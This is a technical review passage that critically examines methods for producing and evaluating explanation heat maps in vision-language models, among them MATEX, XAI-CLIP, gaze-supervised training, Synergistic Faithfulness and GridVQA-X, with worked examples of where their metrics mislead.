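### Turning report phrases into image zones

MATEX, a method from January 2026, corrects a gradient map using the anatomical terms in a radiology report. Imran, Lee and Lee (2026), in *MATEX*, start from a gradient map $A_{grad}$ of CLIP's matching score. A set of rules converts phrases such as "left base" into fixed rectangles in the image. The weight $M$ is 1 outside the rectangle and rises smoothly to $\lambda_s$ at its centre. The final map is

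$$A = 0.5\,A_{grad} + 0.2\,A_{flow} + \lambda_c\,(C \odot A_{grad}) + 0.2\,(M \odot A_{grad})$$

$A_{flow}$ is a weighted sum of the class token's attention to the patches in each layer. $C$ is lower for patches that receive varying attention across layers, but it should be close to 1 for most patches, because attention weights spread over 50 tokens are small and so are their differences.

The formula limits how far the prior can shift a map towards the zone named in the report, though Imran and colleagues write that it will do so when the original map highlights the wrong area. With $\lambda_s = 3.5$, the highest value they tried, and $\lambda_c = 0.3$, the gradient map has a total weight of about 1.5 at the centre of the zone and 1.0 outside it. A patch in the zone can overtake one outside only if its gradient value was at least two thirds as high, unless the attention term makes up the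 difference, and a patch with no gradient gains nothing from the prior.

The published coordinates also raise a problem because they place "right apex" in the right half of the image and "left base" in the left half. Radiologists conventionally view a frontal chest X-ray as if facing the patient, so the patient's right lung appears on the left of the image. If the coordinates run from left to right, as they normally do, these examples brighten the wrong lung.

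Even with correct coordinates, the prior takes the finding's location from the radiologist's description. A rectangle drawn from the words "left mid lung" would overlap the annotated region even if no model were used. CLIP also receives those words, but the Grad-ECLIP experiments suggested that it makes little use of "left", so MATEX could add a location that had no effect on the matching score.

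The experiments used MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with report phrases and annotated regions. The table gives the image results for MATEX and M2IB, the information-bottleneck method.

| Measure | M2IB | MATEX |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence drop (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Confidence increase (higher is better) | 45.9% | 47.6% |
| Retraining (higher is better) | 38.7% | 37.9% |

These differences are small, and M2IB does slightly better in the retraining test. Imran and colleagues claim better spatial precision and list localisation accuracy among their measures, but they give no overlap scores and support the claim with five example images. They also don't test MATEX without the anatomical prior, so the results don't show what the prior contributes.

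Segmentation models offer another way to correct a map. MedCLIP-SAMv2 uses a heat map to prompt the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which then outlines the structure at that position. Because SAM determines the outline, the refined region would cover the whole heart even if the original model had recognised an enlarged heart by one edge. Its IoU would then rise even though the region was no better at locating the evidence the model used.

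### XAI-CLIP and selective perturbation

*XAI-CLIP* (Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues, February 2026) uses anatomy to decide which parts of an image to cover when explaining MedSAM, a version of SAM that outlines organs in medical scans. A separate region finder based on CLIP locates the organs by comparing the scan with learned text prompts for each one. This finder is the language component, as MedSAM itself is not a vision-language model.

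XAI-CLIP then slides a square of 64 by 64 pixels across the image in steps of 32 pixels, skipping positions that do not touch the marked region. At each remaining position, it covers the pixels inside the square, runs MedSAM again and compares the new organ outline with the original using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

The values for the tested squares describe the original MedSAM, because they come from changes in its output. XAI-CLIP tested no squares in the dark area outside the region, but a reader could easily mistake that darkness for evidence that the area did not affect the output.

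| | Ordinary occlusion | XAI-CLIP occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| IoU | 0.496 | 0.975 |
| Time, first computer | 401 s | 151 s |
| Time, second computer | 308.5 s | 94.4 s |

The time saving is substantial. The overlap gains, 44.6% for Dice and 96.7% for IoU, are much harder to interpret because Alzubaidi and colleagues describe the scores in two ways. In their methods section, they define the scores as the overlap between MedSAM's outlines before and after occlusion. By that definition, a Dice score of 0.987 would mean that covering the selected squares hardly changed the output, so the squares contained little necessary evidence. In their discussion, they instead treat the scores as overlap with the true organ. In that case, much of the gain follows from the design, since only squares near the predicted organ can receive a value.

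The figures for ordinary occlusion are also inconsistent. For any pair of regions, IoU equals Dice divided by (2 − Dice), so an average Dice of 0.683 implies an average IoU of at least 0.518 over the same images. The IoU gain could then be at most 88%.

XAI-CLIP's region finder is another weak point. Alzubaidi and colleagues split 50 labelled samples into 80% for training and 20% for validation. The regions the finder produced had a Dice score of 0.64 for the liver, but 0.24 for the spleen and 0.16 for the pancreas. When the finder misses an organ, XAI-CLIP may never test the squares that cover it.

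When Alzubaidi and colleagues tried the random-masking method RISE, it produced inverted maps, with the lowest values on the organ and higher values around it. They suggest that MedSAM relies more on an organ's boundary and surroundings than on its interior. If so, restricting the search to the organ leaves out some of the evidence it is meant to find.

### The hospital label in the corner

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.80 because a label in the corner identifies a hospital where pneumonia was common in the training data. Its heat map places 60% of its total relevance on the label, 30% on a hazy area that radiologists have marked, and 10% elsewhere in the lungs. An anatomical mask then removes everything outside the chest, including the label, which was the most important evidence for the score. The relevance mass in the marked area rises from 0.30 to 0.75. A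 doctor could have noticed the problem in the original map, but the masked map makes it look as though the model relied mainly on the hazy area.

The mask could also improve the heat map. Heat-map methods make errors, such as the background peaks in CLIP's raw attention, and if the bright label is such an error, removing it makes the map more faithful. The two cases can produce exactly the same maps before and after correction, so they can't be distinguished by overlap, but they can be by covering each region and running the original model again.

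| Covered region | Score if the model relies on the label | Score if it relies on the hazy area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Label, brightest in the original map | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Hazy area, brightest in the corrected map | 0.78 | 0.30 |

A full test would run deletion twice on the unchanged model, once in the order given by the original map and once in the order given by the corrected map. Each step should remove an area of the same size and fill it in the same way. If the score falls faster with the corrected map, the prior has probably suppressed noise; if it falls more slowly, the prior has removed evidence. The deletions must be able to include the corner, because a test confined to the chest would ignore the same regions as the mask. Researchers should also cover the label and the hazy area together, in case either alone is enough for the diagnosis.

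For some networks, part of the answer follows from the mathematics. The convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues used averages its final feature grid and applies one linear layer. Its class activation map $M_c$, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW(z_c - b_c)$$

where $z_c$ is the score for class $c$, $b_c$ a constant and $HW$ the number of grid positions. The map is an exact division of the score, so masking it discards part of the score rather than an error in estimating it. The remaining uncertainty is about where the information came from, since each position in the final grid also draws on its surroundings.

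*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) applies a deletion test to boxes drawn by radiologists. In 276 cases with a single box, covering the box changed 37.6% of answers from Gemma-4-26B, 35.3% from the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B and 13.3% from Qwen3-VL-32B. For enlarged hearts, it changed 35.1% of MedGemma's answers but only 3.0% of Qwen3-VL's. An anatomical correction that moved each heat map onto the radiologist's box would therefore often highlight an area the answer did not need. Covering the box may still have made some of the unchanged answers less probable.

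### Training with radiologists' gaze

Recording where radiologists look while they read an X-ray and dictate their report is cheaper than asking them to draw boxes. In *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023) matched dictated keywords with the eye movements recorded around them, then used these matches to train classifiers to localise each abnormality. Localisation improved without affecting classification, which shows that a heat map can come closer to human judgement without any gain in the accuracy of the predictions.

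In *Eyes on the Image*, Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025) used radiologists' gaze both to train a model and to evaluate its heat maps. The model produces a 14 by 14 heat map, and part of the training loss penalises differences between this map and the radiologist's fixations. They report that fixation supervision raised AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones, by 4.4% and F1, which combines precision and recall, by 13.3%. The correlation between the maps and the fixations reached 0.306, so the fixations account for only about 9% of the variation in the maps.

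A small decoder produces this map from the model's combined features. Like a written box, the map is another output trained to match human data. The gain in accuracy suggests that gaze supervision changed what the classifier uses, but the correlation does not show that it uses the highlighted patches.

CoGaze, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, applies the supervision directly to the similarity between words and patches. For each dictated sentence, it turns the fixations into a distribution $G$ over the patches, highest where the radiologist looked and fading gradually around that point. It turns the similarities between sentence and patches into a second distribution $S^{t2p}$, and does the same from patches to sentences for $S^{p2t}$. The training loss is

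$$L_G = \lambda\,JS(G \,\|\, S^{t2p}) + (1-\lambda)\,JS(G^T \,\|\, S^{p2t})$$

where $JS$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far two distributions differ and $\lambda$ balances the two directions. The model needs gaze only during pretraining. Its score for classifying diseases without task-specific training improved by up to 23.2% over earlier methods, but CoGaze also adds patient history and disease labels, so this figure does not isolate the effect of gaze.

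Gaze is an imperfect guide to evidence. Radiologists look at some areas to rule out disease, and they can recognise a large abnormality without looking at all of it. A model trained with perfect gaze data might still rely on other parts of the image. In the hospital-label example, training could move the heat map onto the lungs while the prediction still depended on the label.

Removing the finding from the image tests more directly whether a model relies on it. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) compares the reports models generate from the diseased area alone with those they generate when that area is removed. Making the same comparison before and after training a model on gaze data would show whether the training changed the evidence the model uses or only its heat map.

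### Training CLIP on its own heat maps

SFF-CLIP, from July 2026, needs no outside annotation of regions. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained CLIP Fine-Tuning with Self-Annotated Region Alignment*, extract up to five phrases from each caption, such as "black car", and compute a Grad-ECLIP map $H_t$ for each phrase $t$. They use the map to combine the patch features $F_i$ into one region vector:

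$$F_{r_t} = \sum_i H_{ti}\,F_i$$

Training brings this vector closer to the vector of its own phrase and moves it away from those of other phrases. It also continues CLIP's usual matching of whole images and captions. Each phrase's weight is proportional to the highest value in its map, so words that match nothing visible have little influence. For a photograph captioned "Beer and bananas are prepared for dinner on Tuesday", the weight was 0.209 for "bananas" and 0.017 for "Tuesday".

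The table compares the original CLIP, SFF-CLIP, and a version of CLIP trained further on the same images and captions but without region matching. All three use 16-pixel patches.

| Task | Original CLIP | Whole images only | SFF-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in COCO boxes | 41.4% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Naming objects in COCO outlines | 30.6% | 33.4% | 52.1% |
| Detecting kinds of object not annotated in detector training | 19.4 | 20.1 | 28.8 |
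| Dividing VOC photographs into labelled regions (IoU) | 63.2% | 73.8% | 79.7% |
| Finding the right photograph for a caption | 73.6% | 76.9% | 77.4% |

The middle column shows that extra training alone explains little of the gain in naming and detecting objects, but more than half of the gain in dividing photographs into regions. In a separate test, removing the phrase weights lowered box accuracy from 57.8% to 39.5%, below that of the original CLIP.

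These results show that Grad-ECLIP maps contain useful information about where objects are, but not that the maps are faithful. The method can repeat CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP recognises boats by the water, its map for "boat" covers the water, and training then matches the water patches to "boat".

A map made after this training describes SFF-CLIP and can't show what the original model used. The new model's patches match the text better, so simple similarity maps look cleaner. But the matching score still comes from the class token, so these maps don't explain that score any more than CLIP's did.

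### Pointing gestures

A heat map can also be an input that helps a model find an object. *CAPE* (Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs in which a person points at something and refers to it in words. It draws one heat map as a blurred line from the head through the fingertip to the edge of the image, and another as a blurred line from the wrist through the fingertip. Each map goes to a separate detector, along with the photograph and the text. CLIP then helps choose between the detectors' boxes by comparing the content of each with the text.

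On the YouRefIt dataset, CAPE scored 75.0 at an IoU threshold of 0.25, compared with 71.1 for the best earlier method. At a threshold of 0.75, it scored 35.7 against 39.0. The gesture maps therefore help CAPE identify the right object, but its boxes are less exact. At the 0.25 threshold, adding the head line to a single detector raised the score from 70.8 to 72.9, while adding the wrist line lowered it to 69.6. The rest of the improvement came from combining the two detectors.

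The lines in these maps follow the person's body and would be the same if the detector ignored them, so they show where the person pointed but don't explain the detector's predictions. Researchers could test whether the detector used the gesture by redirecting the line towards another object of the same kind, leaving the photograph and the words unchanged, and seeing whether the predicted box moves.

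## Testing explanation methods on joint use of image and text

Covering a highlighted region and running the model again can fail to show whether the model used that region when the text alone is enough for the answer. Suppose a model receives a chest X-ray that clearly shows pneumonia and notes that name the diagnosis. If either one is enough for it to answer "pneumonia" with full confidence (cross-modal redundancy), covering the region won't change the answer, even if the model used it.

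When researchers delete parts of the X-ray, the model's confidence stays at 1.0 because of the notes. Even a heat map that correctly ranks the hazy area first therefore gets a deletion score of 1.0, the worst possible. The confidence also stays at 1.0 when researchers start from a blank X-ray and add parts back, so every map, even a random one, gets a perfect insertion score. Insertion minus deletion is therefore 0 for every map.

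Ky and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Is there a tennis racket?". They treat a human-drawn box around the racket as a perfect explanation, and deleting the boxed area hardly changes the model's confidence. But a flat confidence curve can have two causes, as the table of model confidence shows.

| Input | Either is enough | Only the text matters | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
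| Image and text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Text only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting image regions has no effect in the first two cases. But if only the text matters, the correct heat map is blank, and the racket box's bad score is correct. The tennis question is probably an example of this, because a model given the photograph without the question has no basis for answering "yes". Redundancy is more likely when the text also contains evidence, as the doctor's notes do.

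In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) estimated how common redundancy is. They used partial information decomposition, which divides the information about a model's answer into four parts: what the image and text both provide (redundancy), what only the image provides, what only the text provides, and what only the two together provide (synergy). To estimate these parts, they replaced the image or the text with noise and compared the model's answers.

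Redundancy and image-only information were consistently small across 26 generative models and four multiple-choice datasets. Synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which asks whether objects are present. Synergy was lower and text-only information was higher on the other two datasets, one of them medical. Models with more synergy lost more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image, with rank correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE.

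These estimates describe whole datasets, so individual examples can still be redundant. They also depend on the estimation method. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* applies the same kind of decomposition to the internal representations of six models and reports low synergy.

### Synergistic Faithfulness

In May 2026, Ky and colleagues proposed a measure called Synergistic Faithfulness, which removes image patches and words together. It needs an explanation that ranks both. Let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the top-ranked share $k$ of the patches and of the words, and let $I_\emptyset$ and $T_\emptyset$ be the image and text with everything hidden. At each step, the measure computes the same four-term difference that defines an interaction between two players, once for deletion and once for insertion:

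$$syn_{del}(k) = f(I \setminus I_k, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k, T) - f(I, T \setminus T_k) + f(I,T)$$

$$syn_{ins}(k) = f(I_\emptyset \cup I_k, T_\emptyset \cup T_k) - f(I_\emptyset \cup I_k, T_\emptyset) - f(I_\emptyset, T_\emptyset \cup T_k) + f(I_\emptyset, T_\emptyset)$$

The final score averages the areas under the two curves:

$$F_{syn} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \left[syn_{del}(k) + syn_{ins}(k)\right]dk$$

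Here $f$ is the probability of the model's original answer. Ky and colleagues hide patches by blurring them heavily and hide the words of the question by replacing them with padding tokens. They leave the instructions around the question in place.

Both curves start at 0. Whatever the explanation, they end at the same value:

$$D = f(I,T) - f(I_\emptyset,T) - f(I,T_\emptyset) + f(I_\emptyset,T_\emptyset)$$

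$D$ is the interaction between the whole image and the whole question. It depends on the model and the example but not on the explanation, which affects only the shape of the curves between 0 and $D$.

### One decisive patch and one decisive word

For example, suppose that only one patch and one word can affect the answer, and that the model needs both. If an explanation ranks both first, $syn_{ins}$ is 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1 as soon as they are inserted, and $syn_{del}$ is 0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 1 as soon as they are deleted, so the final score is 1. With a random ranking, both are in the top share $k$ with probability $k^2$, so the average score is $\int_0^1 k^2\,dk = 1/3$.

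If either one is enough, $syn_{ins}$ becomes 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1 and $syn_{del}$ becomes 0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1. The same correct explanation now scores -1, and a random ranking averages -1/3.

| Position of the patch and word | Both needed | Either is enough | Each adds half | Only the word matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both first | 1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, on average | 1/3 | -1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

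The measure therefore gives high scores to explanations that find complementary evidence, where the model needs both the image and the text. When the image and text are redundant, the correct explanation gets the lowest score in the table, and one that ranks the decisive patch and word last scores higher. When the image and text contribute independently, the measure cannot distinguish a correct explanation from a random one. Even when the model needs both, a perfect image map scores 0 if the explanation ranks the decisive word last.

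Ky and colleagues introduced the measure because ordinary deletion penalises correct maps when information is redundant, and they write that it reduces this problem. They do not discuss negative scores. They list as limitations the computation the measure requires and the restriction to question answering with mid-sized open models. However, they chose datasets designed to limit answers from language alone, which should reduce the problem but not remove it from the measure.

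Dividing each score by $D$ would fix the simple case. The correct explanation would then score 1 and a random one 1/3, whether the model needs both inputs or only one. The division needs no further model runs, because the last step of each curve already gives $D$. However, the result becomes unstable when $D$ is close to zero, so researchers would have to leave those examples out. The division would also fail when an example contains both complementary and redundant evidence, because the two partly cancel in $D$. Partial information decomposition avoids this by estimating redundancy and synergy separately, but for a dataset rather than for a heat map.

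### The correlation with the exact index

Ky and colleagues checked their measure, Synergistic Faithfulness, against the Shapley interaction index on 200 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.92. Calculating this index for every patch and word is impossible in practice, because an input can have about 2,000 of them. They therefore grouped patches and words into eight players. One contained all the top-ranked patches, another all the top-ranked words, and each of the remaining six a mixture of other patches and words. Eight players give only 256 combinations, so the index can be calculated exactly for this smaller game. This took an average of 281 seconds per example, compared with 11 for Synergistic Faithfulness.

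The high correlation is good evidence that Synergistic Faithfulness approximates the grouped index. Both apply the four-term difference to the same two groups, but Synergistic Faithfulness does so only with the rest of the input fully visible or fully hidden, while the index also covers cases where the rest is partly visible.

It is weaker evidence that the measure ranks explanations correctly. The correlation was 0.90 even for random explanations, so much of the agreement may come from differences in $D$ between examples. The index has the same problem with redundancy, since in the simple case above it is also negative for a decisive patch and word that can replace each other.

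### AttnLRP and the benchmark

Ky and colleagues tested eight explanation methods and a random baseline on three generative models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL-3.5-2B, though their appendix lists the older InternVL2-2B instead of InternVL-3.5-2B. The questions came from RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, and from two multiple-choice datasets, CVBench and MMStar.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, had the highest overall score. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. The method starts from the model's score for an answer token and passes this score, called relevance, back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs at each step. When a layer multiplies attention weights by value vectors, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two. It treats the scaling factor in normalisation layers as a constant and passes relevance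 through non-linear activations unchanged.

AttnLRP's developers recommend a further rule to reduce noise in the image encoder. Ky and colleagues left this rule out because it produced invalid numbers. The image maps from their reduced version of AttnLRP were not sharply localised.

The table shows scores averaged over the three models. The last column is the estimated improvement over random explanations, adjusted using a statistical model for differences between models, datasets and examples. Grad×Rollout is the gradient-weighted attention method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

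| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Grad×Rollout | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input×Gradients | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.011 |
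| Token Activation Map | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0 |

Token Activation Map and LLaVA-CAM, the two methods designed for generative vision-language models, did little better than random. Ky and colleagues suggest that these methods highlight conspicuous objects instead of the evidence the model combined with the question. One example question is whether there is a person in the picture. The person is at the far right of a boat, but both methods highlighted the cattle in the middle. However, this example compares the maps with what a human would mark, so it shows a lack of plausibility more directly than a lack of faithfulness.

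The scores of the three attention-based methods are too close to rank them with confidence. AttnLRP comes first only on RePOPE, and the overall scores are close to the RePOPE scores, so RePOPE seems to have most of the weight in the overall score. If the three datasets are weighted equally, Grad×Rollout and attention rollout both average 0.109 and AttnLRP averages 0.107.

The good result for attention rollout is also a reason for caution, because the method produces the same map for a given input whichever answer the model chooses.

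The scores also depend more on the model than on the method. On RePOPE, random explanations scored 0.126 on InternVL, higher than the best method scored on Qwen2.5-VL (0.079) or LLaVA-1.5 (0.036). The shared endpoint $D$ would produce this pattern if InternVL's answers depended more on combining the image with the question. Most of the attention methods' advantage also comes from InternVL. On MMStar, for example, Grad×Rollout scored 0.276 on InternVL and random explanations scored 0.172, but both scored 0.068 on Qwen2.5-VL.

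The benchmark leaves out Eagle because Eagle does not rank words, and it leaves out FIxLIP and MultiSHAP because they would take too many model runs. It therefore doesn't compare the attention methods with methods that directly measure interactions between words and image regions.

### Conflicting rankings for images and words

Ky and colleagues also ranked the methods by ordinary insertion minus deletion, once for image patches and once for words. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of -0.06. The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, but with only nine entries ranked, neither value differs clearly from zero. They attribute the conflict between the rankings to redundancy and conclude that testing one modality at a time is unreliable.

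A simpler explanation for part of the conflict between the two tests could be that a method ranks patches well and words badly. Xiu and colleagues also found little redundancy and a lot of synergy on POPE, the forerunner of RePOPE.

The image scores on Qwen2.5-VL also look odd. They lie between -0.005 and 0.008 for all methods on all three datasets, while those on InternVL reach 0.212. Redundancy would flatten the Qwen2.5-VL curves, but so would a mismatch between positions in the heat map and the patches that the test blurred. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

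The word scores contain a clearer anomaly, a random baseline of -0.633 for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE. A random order should average about zero, since the model then receives equally random selections of words in insertion and deletion. The test may have reused the same "random" order for questions with nearly identical wording, so that the decisive word always came late. Whatever the cause, it could also have affected the other methods' word scores, so the conflict between the rankings is weak evidence of redundancy.

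### Artificial scenes and CLEVR-XAI

Artificial images avoid the problems of deletion because researchers can decide in advance which objects determine the answer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced an early test of this kind. Its 10,000 images show three to ten coloured shapes at random positions on a plain grey surface. The program that generates each question also identifies the relevant objects, and the test measures how much of a heat map's relevance falls on them. The test uses only unmodified images of the kind the model was trained on.

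For 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", only one object is relevant. Since the background is the same everywhere, a model that answers reliably must get its information from that object. Arras and colleagues expect the relevance to lie mostly inside the object's outline but not to fill it, because the model may need only part of the object.

Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparisons or relations and have no single correct region. If the question asks how many objects are left of the grey cube, the region could include only the cube or also the objects to be counted. Arras and colleagues therefore define several masks for each question, from the narrowest set of objects to every object in the scene. The appropriate mask depends on how the model computes the answer, which cannot be determined from the program behind the question.

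### Two models with known training scenes

*GridVQA-X* (June 2026) tries to solve this problem by controlling how the model learns as well as what the images contain. Its images are grids of coloured shapes. A typical question is "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?", where the red squares are the targets and the blue circle is the anchor. Harder questions have two or three anchors.

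The benchmark trains two copies of the same architecture, MDETR, on different scenes. The scenes for the spatial model contain lookalikes, such as red squares to the right of the circle, so simply counting red squares usually gives the wrong answer. For questions with several anchors, the generator also prevents the model from ignoring one of them. If $V_i$ is the set of positions that satisfy the relation to anchor $i$, it places a lookalike in

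$$C_k = \left(\bigcap_{i \neq k} V_i\right) \setminus V_k$$

whenever this area is not empty. The lookalike satisfies every relation except the one to anchor $k$, so a model that ignores anchor $k$ counts one object too many.

The scenes for the shortcut model contain no lookalikes, so counting all the red squares always gives the right answer. In the spatial model's scenes, this method is right 36% of the time.

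The shortcut model was right 100% of the time on its own scenes and 49% of the time on the spatial model's scenes. Its mistakes support the intended explanation, that it doesn't distinguish lookalikes from the objects asked about. It was always right on questions about only one kind of object, such as whether there is a red circle, and right at least 80% of the time on questions that compare the numbers of different objects. On relational counting questions in crowded scenes, it was right at most 6% of the time, as expected if it counted the lookalikes too. On relational yes-or-no questions, it was right about half the time, which fits a model that answers "yes" whenever it finds a lookalike. Comparing its wrong counts with the total number of matching objects would test this explanation directly.

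### What high accuracy proves

The spatial model correctly answered 98% to 100% of each kind of question in its own scenes. This rules out the shortcuts the scenes were designed to prevent, but does not show exactly which objects the model used.

*GridVQA-X* treats the targets and anchors as the only correct explanation, on the grounds that changing any other object cannot change the correct answer. This is true only if the changed object stays irrelevant. If a red square moves from the right of the blue circle to the left, the correct answer increases by one. A model that counts correctly therefore has to use the square's position, even if only to exclude the square from the count.

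The model could also reach the answer in different ways. If there are seven red squares and three are to the right of the circle, it could count the four on the left or subtract three from seven. Both procedures are always right when every red square is on one side or the other, but subtracting relies heavily on the lookalikes. The paper counts MultiSHAP's highlighting of lookalikes as a failure to apply the spatial relation, but the highlighting may partly reflect how the model reached its answer.

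### Results for DIME, MultiViz and MultiSHAP

The main test compares how much relevance each method places on the targets and anchors. *GridVQA-X* reports that MultiViz, which uses second gradients, gave both models a relevance mass of about 0.44. MultiSHAP, which estimates interactions by masking, gave the shortcut model a higher value (0.689) than the spatial model (0.616). The paper concludes that these methods cannot distinguish spatial reasoning from the shortcut.

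These figures are close to the averages for sparse scenes, with each model tested on its own kind of scene. The table shows the published results averaged over the 19 kinds of question at each density. It includes results for DIME, which separates the effects of image or text alone from their joint effects.

| Method | Sparse: spatial model | Sparse: shortcut model | Crowded: spatial model | Crowded: shortcut model |
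|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Testing the models on different scenes makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose both scenes have two red squares to the left of a blue circle, but only the spatial scene also has two red squares to the right. Assume that the spatial model's only evidence is the left squares (the targets) and the circle (the anchor). A perfect map of the shortcut model spreads relevance evenly over all the red squares and assigns none to the circle.

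| Scene | Perfect map of the spatial model | Perfect map of the shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| With lookalikes | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Without lookalikes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If each model is given only its own scenes, a perfect map for either model has a relevance mass of 1.0, so equal scores don't show that a method failed to distinguish the models. MultiSHAP's higher score for the shortcut model may be due to easier scenes, in which a map that marks every red square stays inside the correct region.

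The two models' maps should differ on the same scenes with lookalikes, where the shortcut model's map should mark all the red squares but not the circle. *GridVQA-X* includes runs of the shortcut model on the spatial model's scenes, but the figures it uses to compare the models come from separate scenes. Reporting relevance separately for targets, anchors and lookalikes would show the difference much more clearly than a single total.

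The benchmark also gives evidence about precision without comparing the two models. On the spatial model's scenes, MultiSHAP had an average IoU of about 0.5, DIME about 0.2 and MultiViz about 0.05. MultiViz therefore marked only fragments of the right objects, although it put nearly half of its relevance on them. As with any comparison against a known region, this is a fault only if the model used more of each object than MultiViz marked.

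*GridVQA-X* also tests methods that measure the amount of interaction with a single number. EMAP, which compares a model's predictions with their best approximation by separate image and text parts, attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction. *GridVQA-X* calls this a hallucination, but the shortcut does combine the modalities, because the model needs the words to determine which objects to count and the image to count them. EMAP may therefore have correctly detected interaction, even though it cannot identify what kind.

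The paper also predicts that the amount of interaction will rise with the number of anchors. For the spatial model, it fell between one anchor and three, from 0.821 to 0.673 with EMAP and from 0.921 to 0.629 with InterSHAP, the method of Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues. More anchors make the question harder, but they don't necessarily increase the share of the prediction that depends on combining image and text, because the model already needs both with a single anchor.

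A stronger check on the models would be to change one object at a time. Moving the blue circle past a red square should change the spatial model's count but not the shortcut model's. Researchers could then compare each model's heat maps with the objects that affected its count, instead of inferring those objects from its accuracy.

### Word maps in document search

Artificial images can also test maps that link a single word to patches. ColPali, a model for searching documents, encodes a page as an image and compares each token of the search query with every patch. It takes the best match for each token and adds these up:

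$$LI(q,d) = \sum_{i=1}^{N_q} \max_{j}\,\langle E_q(i),\, E_d(j)\rangle$$

$E_q(i)$ is the vector of query token $i$, $E_d(j)$ is the vector of patch $j$, and $N_q$ is the number of tokens. ColPali's heat map for a word shows the similarity between that word and each patch.

*Needle in a Patched Haystack* (Zimmermann and Boussard, 2025) criticises these maps because similarity does not measure a patch's effect on the output, and because each patch vector also contains information from the rest of the page. The first objection is only partly right for ColPali. ColPali computes its score from these similarities, whereas CLIP's score does not use the final patch tokens. However, only the highest similarity for each word counts. If a word's two highest similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, the map shows both patches as almost equally bright, although the second contributes nothing to the score. Deleting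 the first patch would still lower the score by only 0.01, because the second would take its place. The redundancy problem between image and text therefore also occurs between patches.

To test the maps, Zimmermann and Boussard generated pages that fit the model's patch grid exactly and placed a target at every position in turn. In the simplest version, the target was a black patch on a white page. In the others, it was a word, and the rest of the page was blank, filled with another word, or filled with unrelated text. They tested ColPali, the similar model ColQwen, and Gemma-3 4B, which its developers did not train for document search.

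ColPali's map never had its highest value on the black patch, wherever the patch was placed, although the patch usually ranked near the top. A ring of patches near the bottom left also behaved differently from the rest of the page, and Zimmermann and Boussard traced this to the model's image features. ColQwen's accuracy also depended on position, ranging from 0% to 50% when the page contained a single word. Both models located words better on pages full of text, which are closer to their training data, so the black-patch test is weak evidence of how the maps perform on ordinary documents.

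A related word elsewhere on the page made the target harder to find for ColPali and ColQwen, but easier for Gemma. The map may still be correct when the related word is a distraction, because the model itself may have matched the query with that word.

Whether a map is wrong to miss the target depends on whether the target affected the search score. Zimmermann and Boussard measure where the map is brightest, but not how the score changes when the target is removed. Comparing the scores of each page and a copy without the target would show this. If the score falls but the map is brightest elsewhere, the map has missed evidence. If the score does not change, the model may have failed to read the word or found a substitute, so the map is not necessarily wrong.
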